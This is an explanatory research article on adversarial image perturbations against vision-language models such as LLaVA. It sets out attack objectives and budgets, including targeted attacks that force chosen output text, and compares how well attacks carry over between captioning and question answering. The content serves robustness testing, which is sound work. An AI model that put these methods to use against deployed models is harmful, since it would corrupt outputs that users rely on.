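# Why adversarial image perturbations change only a few visual attributes and fail to transfer between captioning and visual question answering

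## How vision-language models read images, and how their encoders are attacked

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. It can caption a photograph or answer a question about it, depending on the text it is given. Researchers often test attacks on LLaVA, an open model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, and were still attacking its 2023 version, LLaVA-1.5, in 2026.

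Vision-language models, like other image networks, can give badly wrong output when someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it often makes only part of the model's output wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus and two people at a stop. After an attack, the caption may mention a truck, while the model still answers "two" when asked how many people are waiting. The type of vehicle, its colour and the number of people are all visual attributes, meaning things one can ask or say about an image. The puzzle is why a perturbation changes some attributes but not others.

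This matters for safety testing because developers measure robustness by attacking a model and counting what survives. If the attack reaches only a few attributes, the rest survive by default and the model looks safer than it is. Weak attacks have also overstated robustness in other ways. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack using 10,000 optimisation steps made LLaVA output the attacker's chosen sentences on every image tested, but the attack worked much less often with 500 steps. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that several encoders trained to resist attack kept only limited robustness against stronger attacks.

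### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In LLaVA, this mechanism is a small network called the projector.

The photograph of the bus first enters the vision encoder. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs to place a picture and a fitting caption close together in one feature space. The "14" means that each patch is 14 × 14 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels splits into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch.

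All 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted mixture of the other vectors to each one, so the vector for a patch of wheel also carries information about the bus around it. The output is a patch token for each square, plus the class token, which summarises the whole image. CLIP uses the class token to compare a picture with a caption. LLaVA instead uses the patch tokens from the second-last layer, as Schlarmann and colleagues note.

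At this resolution the patch tokens form a table of 256 × 1,024 numbers, the size *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives for the encoder it attacks. The released LLaVA-1.5 takes larger images of 336 × 336 pixels, an increase introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). That makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) lists the encoder output as 576 × 1,024. The rest of the process is the same for both token counts.

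The projector then converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each vector grows from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for the conversion, while LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. The language model is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It receives the projected patch tokens and the words of the prompt as one sequence.

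It produces its output one token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of a word. For an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P_\theta(y \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. "What colour is the bus?" may need a single token. A caption needs a dozen or so, and each depends on the ones before it.

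Does damage to the encoder's output have to reach the language model? Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove that it does when the projector is a single matrix $W$. If the attack changes the patch tokens by $\Delta z$, the projected tokens change by at least

$$\|\Delta z\, W\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta z\|_F .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the size of a table of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. They measured this factor at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 would have a size of about 6 after projection. The proof does not strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, because its projector is not a single matrix. It also concerns only the size of the change, and two changes of equal size can have very different effects on what the model writes.

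### The budget and the search

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four. Schlarmann and colleagues call perturbations of 2/255 completely imperceptible, and think a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

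The standard way to choose the changes is projected gradient descent. The attacker first picks an objective $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the attack gets better, and then runs a loop:

1. Add a little random noise to the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, which gives, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the objective.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the helpful direction.
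4. Clip back to the limit any value that has left the budget.
5. Return to step 2.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon]}\big(x'_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_i} \mathcal{L})\big).$$

Mei and colleagues use a step of 1/255 and 100 rounds in their *VEAttack* experiments. Under a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 120 can reach 124 within a few rounds, and clipping then stops it from rising further. Most of the remaining rounds revise which values rise and which fall, since the gradient changes as the rest of the image changes. Several teams use APGD, a variant that adjusts the step size automatically.

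### Two objectives

The loop works with any objective that has a gradient, and the choice of objective separates the two families of attack that matter here.

An end-to-end attack runs through the whole model. The attacker takes a prompt with its correct answer $y$ and makes that answer as improbable as possible. In the notation of Malik and colleagues, slightly expanded:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x + \delta, p).$$

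This is the untargeted version, which only degrades the output. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a sentence and makes the model as likely as possible to produce it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) contains successful targeted attacks on captions at a budget of 1/255. Both versions include the prompt $p$ in the formula, so the attacker optimises for one request. If that request was "describe the image", the number of people at the bus stop is part of the objective only if it appears in the reference caption.

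An undirected feature attack stops at the encoder. Let $f(x)_j$ be the $j$-th of $N$ patch tokens. The attacker lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(x)_j,\, f(x+\delta)_j\big).$$

The formula does not include the prompt, the correct answer or the language model. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths.

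A small case shows how it behaves. Take tokens of two numbers instead of 1,024, and let a clean token be $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the attack turns it into $(4, 3)$, the similarity is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96,$$

so the token has hardly turned. If the attack turns it into $(4, -3)$, the sum on top is $12 - 12 = 0$ and so is the similarity. Doubling the token to $(6, 8)$ leaves the similarity at 1, because only direction counts.

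The token $(-4, 3)$ also scores 0, although it points exactly opposite to $(4, -3)$. The attack is undirected in that its objective treats the two as equally good, rewarding distance from the clean features without specifying a target. The average also doesn't show how similarity is distributed across tokens. An image whose two tokens have similarities 0.96 and 0 has a mean of 0.48, the same as an image whose tokens are both at 0.48. Mei and colleagues argue in *PA-Attack* that, without guidance, the search tends to concentrate on a few tokens.

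The random noise at the start of the loop is necessary for this objective. On the untouched image, every similarity is exactly 1, the maximum, so the gradient is zero and the search could not start.

### What the attacker has to know

An end-to-end attack needs gradients from the entire model, so it requires white-box access, in which the attacker knows everything about the target. A feature attack needs only the encoder, so it requires only gray-box access, in which the attacker knows part of the target. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the target's internals and typically builds the perturbation on a substitute model. The definitions vary slightly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, also count an attacker who can query the target for labels and confidence scores as gray-box.

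Gray-box access is a realistic assumption here because CLIP's weights are public and many vision-language models reuse them. The attack also takes less compute because it doesn't backpropagate through the language model's billions of weights. In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues put the time to attack the full COCO captioning set at 8.5 hours through the encoder alone and 25.5 hours with APGD through the whole model. The longer figure is extrapolated from a subset.

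### Tasks and scores

Researchers run the same model on several tasks to see which attributes an attack has affected. The datasets below appear throughout this literature. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the clean scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B without any attack.

| Task | Dataset | What the model must do | Score | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | COCO | Describe an everyday photograph | CIDEr | 115.5 |
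| Captioning | Flickr30k | Describe an everyday photograph | CIDEr | 77.5 |
| Visual question answering | VQAv2 | Answer a short open question about an image | Accuracy | 74.5 |
| Visual question answering | TextVQA | Answer a question about text in the image | Accuracy | 37.1 |
| Object presence | POPE | Say yes or no to whether an object is there | F1 | 84.5 |

CIDEr scores a caption by the short word sequences it shares with several human-written captions of the same image. Rare sequences get more weight, so "red bus" counts for more than "in the". Scores can exceed 100 on the usual scale. In visual question answering, a model's answer gets full credit if it matches at least three of ten human answers. LLaVA-1.5 gives replies short enough to match because Liu and colleagues trained it with an added instruction: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

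POPE was originally a test for hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the picture. Its yes-or-no questions cover both present and absent objects, with the absent ones drawn at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that tend to appear alongside those in the image. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes") as $2PR/(P+R)$.

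These numbers have different scales, so researchers often convert them to a score reduction rate:

$$\mathrm{SRR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score}} .$$

The *VEAttack* feature attack at 4/255 lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO score from 115.5 to 7.1. The attacked score is 0.061 of the original, which gives an SRR of 93.9%. An SRR of 0% means the attack had no effect on the score, and 100% means the score fell to zero. On some tasks a model can earn points by guessing, so the SRR stays below 100%.

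The clean and attacked scores must come from the same evaluation set-up. Liu and colleagues report a clean TextVQA score of 58.2 for the same 7-billion-parameter model that scores 37.1 in the table. Dividing an attacked score from one evaluation by a clean score from the other would change the SRR substantially, even with the same attack.

### Transfer to another task or to another model

"Transfer" has two meanings in this field. In cross-task transfer, an attacker reuses a perturbed image on the same model for a different task. For example, the attacker perturbs the bus photograph to ruin LLaVA's caption, then gives LLaVA the perturbed photograph with a question about the number of people. In cross-model transfer, the attacker perturbs the photograph for LLaVA and shows it to a different model, possibly for the same task.

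Papers often don't distinguish transfer across models from transfer across tasks. In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues aim for attacks that "can transfer across models and tasks". The survey by Zhang and colleagues uses "transferability" only for transfer across models. It lists success across different prompts as a separate kind of generalisation and has no entry for success across tasks.

An attack's transfer between models is poor evidence that it will transfer between tasks. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed COCO images to attack OpenFlamingo, then gave them to LLaVA, which uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When they gave OpenFlamingo images perturbed for LLaVA, its score fell from 79.7 to 8.3. The shared encoder explains much of this strong transfer between models. But every test asked for a caption, so the results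 don't show whether either model could still have answered questions about the same images.

An end-to-end attack is optimised against one task, and cross-task transfer means success on a different task. An undirected feature attack isn't optimised against any particular task, so every task counts as a transfer task. If such an attack destroys captions but leaves many answers to visual questions intact, the cause cannot be that the attacker optimised for captions.

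## How poorly attacks carry over between captioning and question answering

Mei and colleagues measured cross-task transfer directly in an appendix to *VEAttack*. They ran an end-to-end APGD attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 4/255, once each for COCO captioning, VQAv2 and OK-VQA. They then tested the same model on all three tasks with each set of perturbed images. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the picture. For the photograph of the bus, such a question might be what kind of licence the driver needs.

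The table shows the scores, with score reduction rates in brackets. The last row is the undirected feature attack, which has no task.

| Attack made for | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions | 13.1 (88.7%) | 45.9 (38.4%) | 25.7 (56.4%) |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 (49.4%) | 25.3 (66.0%) | 41.7 (29.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 (62.1%) | 53.3 (28.5%) | 14.6 (75.2%) |
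| No task | 7.1 (93.9%) | 38.4 (48.5%) | 21.9 (62.8%) |

On each benchmark, the end-to-end attack optimised against that benchmark's answers does the most damage. The caption attack removes almost nine tenths of the caption score, yet LLaVA still scores 45.9 on VQAv2 with the same images, down from 74.5. Attacks do transfer partially between tasks. The OK-VQA attack removes 62.1% of the caption score, so Mei and colleagues go too far in calling the damage to other tasks "not obvious".

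It is also lopsided. Attacks made for questions hurt captions more than the caption attack hurts answers: 49.4% against 38.4% for VQAv2, and 62.1% against 56.4% for OK-VQA. But some scores fall further than others under any attack, including one made for the task. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, use a measure that corrects for this. They divide the damage an attack does to a task by the damage done by an attack made for that task:

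$$\eta = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score under the attack}}{\text{clean score} - \text{score under the attack made for this task}} .$$

For the caption attack on VQAv2, this ratio is $(74.5-45.9)/(74.5-25.3) = 58\%$, and in the other direction it is 56%. Between captions and OK-VQA, the two figures are 75% and 70%. So most of the difference between the two directions comes from how far each score can fall.

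Transfer between the two question-answering sets remains poor even after the correction. The VQAv2 attack does 39% of the possible damage on OK-VQA, and the OK-VQA attack does 43% on VQAv2. These are the lowest figures in the matrix, although both sets use COCO photographs, short answers and the same scoring rule. The caption attack does nearly twice as much damage to OK-VQA as the VQAv2 attack does, which suggests that the difference between a sentence and a one-word answer isn't the main obstacle to transfer.

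Sampling error is unlikely to explain that last result. Mei and colleagues computed their attacked scores on 500 random images. With one question per image, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 2.2 points, and the two OK-VQA scores are 16 points apart (25.7 and 41.7). The corresponding gap on VQAv2 is only 7.4 points, so it is less certain.

One possible reason is that a caption covers several attributes while an answer usually covers one. An attacker may have to disturb the vehicle, its colour and the count to make the caption "a red bus at a stop with two people" improbable, but disturbing the count is enough to make the answer "two" improbable. The matrix is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because Mei and colleagues did not record which attributes changed.

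### Changing the prompt within a task

The weak transfer between VQAv2 and OK-VQA suggests that an attack can fail merely because the user asks a different question. Luo, Gu and colleagues tested this in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), using a targeted attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They tried to make a model output "unknown" whatever the prompt, and counted only exact matches as successes. Their prompts included questions that suit any image, questions about the particular image, and requests for a one-word label or a caption.

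They compared three methods. The simplest optimises the image against one prompt, and the next against ten. The third is their own Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, which also starts from ten prompts but keeps altering them during the search:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\delta_p} \; -\log P_\theta(T \mid x+\delta,\; p+\delta_p).$$

Here $T$ is the target text and $\delta_p$ is a change to the vectors that represent the prompt. The image perturbation makes the target more likely while the prompt perturbation makes it less likely, so the search has to find an image that works even against resistant prompts. Luo and colleagues discard $\delta_p$ afterwards and test with ordinary prompts. On OpenFlamingo-9B, the success rates were:

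| Method | General questions | Image-specific questions | Labels | Captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| CroPA, ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

An image optimised against one prompt therefore fails on most others, including most other questions. Adding more prompts soon stops helping much. With 100 prompts instead of ten, the ordinary attack's average was slightly lower, at 60%, and CroPA's rose only from 74% to 77%. Other parts of the input also matter. When Luo and colleagues placed two example images before the attacked one, CroPA's average fell to 70% and the ordinary ten-prompt attack's fell to 54%.

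Caption success rates were higher in some other tests. With "I am sorry" as the target, CroPA succeeded on 72% of OpenFlamingo's captions. On BLIP-2, a different vision-language model, CroPA with five prompts succeeded on 84% of captions, about the same as on questions. The success rate measures how often an attack produces the target text, not how much it damages the output. If a perturbed image made the model call the bus a truck, Luo and colleagues would count that as a failure, because the output wasn't "unknown". Their percentages therefore can't be compared with score reduction rates.

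CroPA images succeeded across many prompts but transferred much less well to other models. Their success rate was near zero on models with very different architectures and around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments and added LLaVA to the models. They confirmed four of the original findings:

- CroPA works for a range of target texts.
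- It beats the ordinary attacks at every number of prompts tested.
- Its success rate rises with more rounds of optimisation.
- It keeps its lead when example images precede the attacked one.

They also found it especially weak on labels and captions, and slow. Perturbing 50 images took more than six hours on a 48 GB graphics processor. They partly blame the random starting noise. In their modified version, the search first moves the encoder's features toward those of a generated picture of the target text. This adds 20 to 25 seconds per image, and they report that it substantially raises the success rate.

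CroPA's exact-match test does not measure how much an attack on one question damages the answers to others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *QAVA* by attacking InstructBLIP at 8/255 on 32 VQAv2 images with 50 questions each. They varied only the questions used to build the attack and kept the task, images and scoring rule fixed.

InstructBLIP has a component between its vision encoder and its language model called the Q-Former, which takes the image features and the question and outputs 32 vectors for the language model. QAVA (query-agnostic visual attack) maximises the mean squared difference between these vectors for the clean and the perturbed image, using randomly chosen questions unrelated to the picture. Like the encoder attack, it is undirected, but it acts one stage later, on features that depend on a question.

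| Attack | Questions used to build it | Score on all 50 questions | Score reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.00 | 0% |
| End-to-end | 1 random, unrelated | 62.81 | 19.5% |
| End-to-end | 1 of the image's own | 57.07 | 26.8% |
| End-to-end | 25 random, unrelated | 54.53 | 30.1% |
| End-to-end | All 50 of the image's own | 42.41 | 45.6% |
| QAVA | 1 random, unrelated | 45.70 | 41.4% |
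| QAVA | 10 random, unrelated | 44.85 | 42.5% |

When an end-to-end attack targets one question, the model still answers most of the others correctly. To do the most damage this way, the attacker needs to know all 50 questions and spend about 20 times as long as QAVA does with ten random ones. QAVA, which attacks features instead of answers, gets close to that result with a single irrelevant question. Covering many prompts therefore matters much less when the attack targets features. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why irrelevant questions work so well.

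Zhang and colleagues ran the end-to-end attack for only 20 rounds, so it may be stronger than it looks. A second attack method with 50 rounds gave similar scores, but Luo and colleagues found that multi-prompt attacks were still improving after 1,000 rounds.

Even when the attacker knew all 50 questions, scores fell unevenly across question types. They fell from 94.3 to 71.1 on yes-or-no questions, from 69.7 to 50.6 on counting questions, and from 67.0 to 17.6 on the rest, which include questions about colours and objects. A model can correctly guess "yes" or a small number more easily than the name of an object, so these scores alone don't show which attributes remained in the image features.

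Zhang and colleagues also had InstructBLIP caption 500 images that had been attacked through questions. An end-to-end attack with ten random questions cut the CIDEr score by 55.5%, from 160.5 to 71.4, and QAVA cut it by 89.5%, to 16.9. Although both attacks were built entirely from questions, they damaged captions about twice as much as answers. The imbalance in the LLaVA matrix therefore also appears in InstructBLIP, where it is stronger.

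Mei and colleagues make QAVA look much weaker, listing it as leaving LLaVA with a COCO score of 79.9. All five caption scores in that row are identical to ones Zhang and colleagues obtained by perturbing images for InstructBLIP with Vicuna-13B and showing them to LLaVA. The row therefore measures transfer across both tasks and models, and is weak evidence of how well QAVA would carry over to captions if the attacker had access to LLaVA itself.

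### Attacking the features that tasks share

Attacking features to affect several tasks is an older idea than today's vision-language models. *FDA* (2019) reported that attacks on a classifier's output scores leave information about the clean image in the network's deeper features. Its Feature Disruptive Attack removed more of that information, and the experiments included caption generation. Also in 2019, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* proposed flattening an inner layer until all its values are equal. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested this attack at 16/255 on public detection and segmentation models, and on four Google Cloud Vision services with 100 images from each dataset. On the Google services, images perturbed using VGG-16,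 a public classifier, reduced accuracy to 23% on image labels and 4.1% on word recognition. The best classification-based attack reduced it to 39% and 15.9%. Each task had its own network, so these results mix transfer across tasks with transfer across models.

Pulfer and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their tasks share one encoder. They froze DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and attached one small network for classifying images and another for segmentation, which labels every pixel. They compared attacks made for each task with an undirected attack on the encoder's patch tokens. All the attacks changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 2.6 out of 255, equivalent to the 40 dB image quality they specify.

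On the smallest version of DINOv2, classification accuracy was 96.3% on unaltered images. It fell to zero under the attack made for classification and 0.1% under the undirected attack, but only to 40.6% under the attack made for segmentation. The segmentation score, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 81.4 to 9.2 under the segmentation attack, 19.8 under the classification attack and 11.6 under the undirected one. By the measure $\eta$, the undirected attack achieved 100% of the possible damage to classification and 97% to segmentation. On a larger DINOv2, it harmed segmentation slightly more than the attack made for segmentation did.

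This is strong evidence against any claim that undirected attacks transfer badly in general. LLaVA's results partly agree, since in every column of the matrix the undirected attack does more damage than any end-to-end attack made for another task. The criticism in *PA-Attack* that undirected attacks concentrate on too few tokens therefore has to be relative. These attacks affect more tasks than end-to-end attacks do, but on question answering they do less damage than the pixel budget allows. On VQAv2, LLaVA scores 38.4 under the undirected attack and 25.3 under the attack made for that task.

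Pulfer and colleagues found the same unevenness in a vision-language model, Google's PaliGemma. They attacked its encoder without using its language model, then tested captions on COCO and answers on VQAv2. The table gives the scores at three attack strengths, again with reduction rates in brackets.

| Average pixel change (out of 255) | Captions (CIDEr) | Counting questions | Yes-or-no questions | Other questions |
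|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| 1.4 | 33.0 (75%) | 50.6 (30%) | 83.4 (13%) | 53.4 (31%) |
| 2.6 | 16.4 (88%) | 38.7 (47%) | 76.0 (21%) | 41.6 (46%) |
| 4.5 | 3.6 (97%) | 25.6 (65%) | 67.5 (30%) | 28.5 (63%) |

The strongest attack lowers the score on every type of question by a smaller percentage than the weakest attack lowers the caption score. Answers still get worse as the pixel changes grow, so damage to the encoder does affect them. Pulfer and colleagues did not test an attack designed for question answering on PaliGemma, so it is unknown how much further its question-answering scores could have fallen at the same attack strength.

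## First explanation: pushing features away without a direction changes only a few tokens

In *PA-Attack*, Mei and colleagues argue that attacks that only maximise the distance from the clean features "always overfit to limited visual attributes without guidance". They offer this as a reason why such undirected attacks do less damage to question answering than the pixel budget allows.

Overfitting here means that the search for a perturbation concentrates on a few tokens, not that a model has fitted its training examples too closely. Mei and colleagues argue that these tokens carry particular attributes, so the attack changes those attributes and leaves the others intact. In the photograph of the bus, the attack might change the tokens that cover the bus and hardly affect those that cover the two people. Their remedy, prototype guidance, also pulls the features toward the average features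 of a group of unrelated images.

### Evidence that a few tokens dominate

Some of the evidence comes from attention weights, which show how much each image patch contributes when the encoder updates its class token, a summary of the image. Mei and colleagues plotted these weights before and after 50 rounds of attack. Without guidance, a few tokens had far larger weights than the rest.

The plot may exaggerate the contrast because its values are scaled by their maximum. Suppose all 256 patches start with equal weight and the attack makes one weight ten times as large. The weights add up to 1 (leaving aside the class token's weight for itself), so each of the other patches loses only about 3.5% of its weight. But if each curve is scaled by its own maximum, those patches seem to fall from 1.0 to about 0.1.

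These weights also measure how much the class token attends to each patch, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens themselves. A patch can gain attention without its vector changing much, and vice versa.

Heatmaps in the supplement to *PA-Attack* show how much each token differs from its clean-image value in each round of the attack, on COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA. Mei and colleagues report that the undirected attack concentrates on the same few token positions throughout. With guidance, the differences spread over many more positions.

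It isn't clear what the cells measure. The text describes differences in token features, which would bear directly on the claim, but the caption refers to attention. Mei and colleagues also don't say whether each panel shows one image or an average over many. If each shows one image, the evidence comes from only three images. If each is an average, the heatmaps are harder to reconcile with the explanation, because the same position may cover a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next, so a position that dominates across many images probably does so for some reason other than the attribute it covers.

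Another result in the paper suggests that changes to a few tokens can't fully explain the attack's effect. Mei and colleagues masked a growing share of the tokens and found that the model still worked reasonably well with half of them, 128, masked. Changing a handful should therefore do little to a caption, yet the undirected attack removes almost all of the COCO score. Perhaps a corrupted token does more harm than a missing one because it can supply false content. Or perhaps the attack changes most tokens, and a few of them much more than the others.

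The average cosine similarity that the undirected attack reaches, which is the quantity it minimizes, would help to decide between these, but Mei and colleagues do not report it. If the attack turned ten of the 256 tokens to point the opposite way and left the rest unchanged, the average would still be $(246 - 10)/256 = 0.92$. To bring the average down to 0.5, the attack would have to change at least 64 tokens.

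### The man in the street

The evidence for the claim about attributes is a small set of example outputs. In one example, Mei and colleagues attacked a photograph of a man in a street in three ways. For each attack, they asked LLaVA for a caption, then asked a VQA question ("Is there someone crossing the street?") and a POPE question ("Is there a man in the street?").

After two of the attacks, AttackVLM-ii and M-Attack, the captions still described the man walking, in one case with his dog on a leash and in the other down a street with a zebra behind him. Because LLaVA still recognised a walking man, it correctly answered "yes" to both questions. Under PA-Attack, the caption described a gold-framed clock, and both answers changed to "no".

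This is how an attack can spoil a caption but fail to transfer to question answering. The failure depends partly on which questions Mei and colleagues asked, though. The two captions name different animals, so at least one is wrong about the animal. If Mei and colleagues had asked what was with the man, at least one of the attacks might well have counted as a success on question answering too.

Two further photographs follow the same pattern. In a portrait, LLaVA still identifies the man after both of the weaker attacks, and describes him as wearing a white shirt and glasses. In a picture of a plane, the plane is still identified. The main subject remains in all three cases, while other details vary and can depend on the request. The captions of the plane picture mention a house with a red roof and people outside an airport, but when Mei and colleagues asked what was under the plane, the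 answers were a green field and a garden.

None of these examples uses the attack shown in the heatmaps. AttackVLM-ii is undirected, but it changes the class token instead of the patch tokens. It is also weaker. At a budget of 4/255, it lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO score to 26.3, while the patch-token attack lowers it to 7.1.

M-Attack, one of the two attacks that left the man in place, did have a direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, designed it to pull random crops of the perturbed image toward the features of a chosen target image. The street example therefore can't establish that the man remained because the attacks lacked a direction. The case for guidance could still hold, because Li and colleagues compute the perturbation on three other versions of CLIP, and it may have transferred poorly to LLaVA's encoder.

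### Why an undirected objective could favour a few tokens

*PA-Attack* reports the overfitting but does not derive it. The argument here is reconstructed from the attack's objective and does not come from Mei and colleagues.

Take a single token $v$ and change it slightly. Part of the change lies along $v$ and only alters its length. Call the remaining part, at right angles to $v$, $e$. For small changes,

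$$1 - \cos(v, v') \approx \frac{\|e\|^2}{2\|v\|^2},$$

where $v'$ is the changed token. When the token $(3, 4)$ becomes $(4, 3)$, for example, $\|e\|^2$ is 1.96 and $\|v\|^2$ is 25, so the formula gives 0.039. The exact value is 0.04.

The change is squared, so doubling it quadruples its contribution. The attack therefore gains more from adding to a change that is already large than from starting a new one.

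For small perturbations, the change in each token is roughly proportional to the change in the pixels. Let $J_j$ be the table of numbers that converts a pixel perturbation $\delta$ into the right-angled change in token $j$. The whole objective, up to a constant, is then

$$Q(\delta) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\|J_j\, \delta\|^2}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

The objective's gradient is zero when $\delta = 0$. If only the overall length of $\delta$ is limited, the best perturbation lies along the direction in pixel space that the encoder amplifies most, relative to the lengths of the tokens.

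*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on a training method, contains the same mathematical argument for changes in a model's output probabilities. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (Kreyssig and Woodland, 2020) applies it to the cosine distance between vectors that represent a speaker's voice. In that work, a single step of an approximate search was enough to find a good direction, and the resulting distance was up to 10,000 times that produced by random noise. An undirected search can therefore settle on a sensitive direction very quickly, although neither paper is about image tokens.

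A case with two tokens shows how this could leave one of them with little or no change. Suppose the two tokens have the same length, and the attacker chooses two numbers, $a$ and $b$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The first token changes by $3a$ and the second by $b$.

- The undirected objective rewards $(3a)^2 + b^2 = 9a^2 + b^2$. The best choice is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the tokens change by 3 and 0.
- A linear pull on both tokens rewards $3a + b$. The best choice is $a \approx 0.95$ and $b \approx 0.32$, so the tokens change by about 2.85 and 0.32.

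With the linear pull, the first token changes about 5% less, and the second token moves instead of staying still. A reference direction supplies this kind of pull because the clean features start away from the destination, so the gradient at the start isn't zero. The improvement is modest, though, as the first token still changes nine times as much as the second.

Real attacks differ from this example in several ways. One is that the budget limits each pixel value separately, not the overall length of the perturbation. If $a$ and $b$ were two pixel values, each limited to 1, the attacker could set both to 1. The tokens would then change by 3 and 1 under either objective, because changing one would not use up budget needed for the other.

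Self-attention lets one pixel affect several tokens, so a change that pushes one token further can pull another back. The gradient of the undirected objective weights the pixel's effect on each token by how far that token has already moved. Suppose raising a pixel pushes the first token one unit further and pulls the second two units back. If the first has already moved by 3 and the second by 1, the weighted sum is $3 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 1$, so the attack raises the pixel and the first token moves further. With a linear objective that weights both tokens equally, the sum is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the attack lowers the pixel. A token that moves early can therefore still limit how far the others move, even when each pixel has a separate limit.

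The lead should not last indefinitely, because cosine similarity saturates. Once a token has turned through an angle $\theta$, the gain from turning it slightly further is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which is 0.09 at 5 degrees, 1 at 90 degrees and 0.17 at 170 degrees. Tokens that have turned most of the way therefore lose their advantage, and others should begin to catch up. The approximation also fails by then. When $(3, 4)$ becomes $(4, -3)$, the formula gives 0.5 but the exact value is 1. The steady concentration in the heatmaps fits the derivation only if the leading tokens don't turn that far, or if something else keeps them ahead.

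The biggest gap in the derivation is that one direction in pixel space can move many tokens, whereas the two-token example assumes that each number moves only one. If the most sensitive direction moved all 256 tokens together, maximizing the undirected objective would favor that direction and spread the damage across the whole image. The derivation explains why the search concentrates on sensitive directions, but it would take measurements to show whether those directions affect only a few tokens.

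### Do the attack's results fit?

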